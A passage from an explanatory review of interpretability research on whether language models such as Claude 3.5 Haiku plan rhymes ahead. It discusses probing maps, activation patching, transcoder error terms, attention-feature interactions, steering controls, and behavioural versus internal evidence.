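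Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". Their algorithm checks whether the giver's name came first or second, then outputs the other name. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes learned the task. With a complex map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size while the parameters were still random.

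Linear maps were more informative than the complex map. In the largest model, the match found with a linear map improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may perform part of the task. Testing on new material also helps. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed on the new names.

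Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

The rhyme experiments are less vulnerable to this problem. Ma and Rui copied whole activations between runs, and Maar and colleagues added an average difference, so neither group trained a function that could work out a rhyme by itself. A study that used a flexible map to search for planned words would need to test the map on unseen rhyme families. It should also run the same search on a model with random parameters. If the search succeeded there, the plan would have come from the map.

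### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Econometricians are expected to state their identification assumptions, which are the assumptions under which their data support a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that people who study the insides of neural networks should do the same. Researchers who use activation patching, for example, assume that the patch doesn't switch on a route the model normally leaves unused, and that their chosen measure captures the behaviour they are studying. A large effect doesn't show that either assumption holds.

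Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. Instead of stating these assumptions, eight relied at least partly on a measure of success, such as the effect of removing a component. The sample was small and deliberately selected, and only one person coded it. A check of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where one would be unlikely to appear. The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts.

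They propose that a paper should say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they failed. Applied to the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" at the line break, the list might include these:

- The features that Lindsey and colleagues changed represent the word "rabbit". The line that ended in "hare" casts some doubt on this.
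- Suppressing the features didn't just damage the model. The new line still rhymed, which supports this.
- No unused route produced the new line. This is harder to check, because the same output could come from either kind of route.

Lin and Liu recognise that such lists could become a formality, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could actually contradict.

### Errors, fixed attention and missing features

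Transcoders only approximate the components they imitate, so a circuit graph includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a brief summary of Anthropic's method, a model rebuilt with the largest transcoder chose the same top token as the original on only 50% of prompts. If much of the influence on "rabbit" passes through error terms, the graph omits much of the explanation. Researchers can report that share, and they can test the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

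The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed. Hanna and Ameisen say their method gives exact direct effects only if these patterns and the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps stay the same. A graph can therefore show that information moved from an earlier word to a later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph linked the first "Sally" directly to the answer but didn't explain why the model had picked out that word. The same gap matters for couplets, because a link from the first line to the rhyme is compatible with both planning and improvisation. Knowing why the model attended to the first line may help to tell them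 apart.

Their solution uses the formula for attention. Before normalisation, a head's attention score depends on the activation x at the current position, the activation y at the earlier position and a matrix W:

score = xᵀWy

If x is approximately a sum of features aᵢuᵢ, and y a sum of features bⱼvⱼ, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

Each term measures how much one pair of features contributes to the head's attention score for the earlier word. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair involved features for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature at "Sally" from the attention calculation in selected heads, the model predicted other names common for aunts. The method still doesn't fully explain why a head attends more to one position than another, because that depends on the scores at every position.

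This experiment also showed why removing a single component can be misleading. Kamath and colleagues had to alter about 3% to 10% of the heads, and they suspect that later heads compensated for the changes. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Removing one head that carries a planned rhyme might therefore have no visible effect. Altering several heads together is a better test, and freezing the others can show whether they had been compensating.

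A feature may also be missing because the tool didn't learn it. Lin and Liu cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one. This may explain why Lindsey and colleagues found no features for a planned word in some poems. Researchers can check by looking for the feature when the model is about to write the word. If a "rabbit" feature is active there but not at the line break in the same layer, its absence at the line break is better evidence that the model hadn't planned the word. If it appears in neither place, the tool may have no such feature. Researchers can then try a larger set of features, or patch whole activations, which doesn't depend on any set of features.

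### States the model never enters

Strong steering can make a model behave in ways that reveal little about its normal operation. Ordinary text may never activate features at five or seven times their usual strength, the levels that Hanna and Ameisen used.

Even a modest change inside a model can affect its behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which patching the apparently correct direction changed a model's behaviour as expected. Activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, had the same effect, so the patch's success didn't show which direction the model normally used.

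Random features of similar strength are a good control for general disturbance, but they don't rule out that an intervention works through a route the model doesn't normally use. Restricting interventions to values that real inputs produce, as Sutter and colleagues do, helps with this. Ma and Rui's patches meet this condition, and their results agree with those from steering, which makes it less likely that extreme values caused the difference between Gemma and the other models. But a patched run still combines the values at the line break from one prompt with the first line of another, which no real prompt would produce.

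Removing a feature from an ordinary run is a useful complement to boosting it, because removal tests a state the model formed without intervention. Hanna and Ameisen did both. A researcher could also lower the steering strength until the activation falls within its usual range and check whether the middle words still change.

### Do claims about intentions need behaviour?

In the draft philosophy paper *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal evidence is too narrow to show that a model has beliefs or intentions. A person who believes something tends to treat it as true in many situations, and changes their mind when the evidence changes. Someone can also accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones can't distinguish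 belief from acceptance. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change the evidence or the practical stakes and see what the model does.

Williams asked whether the features behind a planned rhyme count as intentions. Intentions normally involve commitment, but Williams noted that a word the model didn't choose could still influence the line, and took this as evidence against commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often shape a plan so that they can fall back on another. In the carrot couplet, an active "habit" feature might therefore be a sign of weak commitment to "rabbit" or of a backup plan. Friedman and Duede think researchers can't decide between such readings by studying the features in isolation.

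Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight. Researchers have to see birds fly by flapping their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the training. They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question.

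A defender of internal evidence can answer that testing a model in a new context only gives it another input. A system that only reacts to cues, but matches a planner's output on every input, would pass any behavioural test, whereas an intervention can keep the context fixed and change only the suspected plan. Friedman and Duede themselves quote the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, who say that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". And if a model's planning has no clear effect on its text, as Ma and Rui fear, varying the context may not reveal it.

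This reply refutes the idea that behaviour should always come first, but access to every number in a model doesn't show what the numbers mean. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to their XOR network and still couldn't choose between thousands of explanations. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods, but they say those methods can't provide the whole explanation, or even the largest part of it.

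Their argument is also stronger against claims about intention than against claims about latent planning. An intention should persist and fit with a system's other aims, so one couplet can't show that a model has one. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires only that a representation causes the model to produce the goal word and shapes the words leading up to it. A single well-controlled experiment could show that for one line.

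Behaviour can still help show whether the model has a backup plan. Once Claude had written "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" no longer fitted, so the line hadn't kept that option open. If many lines left room for a second rhyme for as long as possible, a backup would be more plausible. A researcher could then remove the second candidate at the line break and check whether the model stopped leaving room for it.

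### Interventions are measured through outputs

The internal experiments depend on behaviour, because a researcher who changes a hidden state judges the result by the text the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues knew their intervention had worked because the line ended in "habit".

Researchers also use behaviour to name features. They call a feature "rabbit" partly because it makes the model more likely to write about rabbits. Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features seemed to represent the planned word in general, with no special connection to planning. A "rabbit" feature at the line break could therefore reflect either a topic or a plan, depending on what it causes the model to write and when.

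The table compares evidence from outputs alone with evidence that also uses the model's internal states.

| | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Prompts and replies, and sometimes output probabilities | Activations, and the ability to change them |
| Hypotheses it can exclude | Particular cues and habits; backward planning in a sentence where the model knows the answer but writes the wrong verb | Improvisation, if changing the planned word early changes the ending but not the rhyme sound; forward planning alone, if the middle words also change to suit the new ending |
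| Main confound | A learned cue or a shared topic that leads to the same words | A change that affects more than the plan, or creates an unnatural state |
| Cost | Many runs of the model | Low for patching, higher for steering vectors, and close to a second training run for transcoders |
| Largest models tested | Commercial models of undisclosed size, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B among the open models in the rhyme studies; Claude Sonnet 4.5, of undisclosed size, at Anthropic |

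The cost estimates for internal methods come from Ma and Rui. Cost and availability also affect which models researchers can compare. Hanna and Ameisen tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model only through its outputs, because the transcoders they used only covered models up to 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui could still patch that model's activations, but people outside the companies that own the leading commercial models usually can't patch those models' activations.
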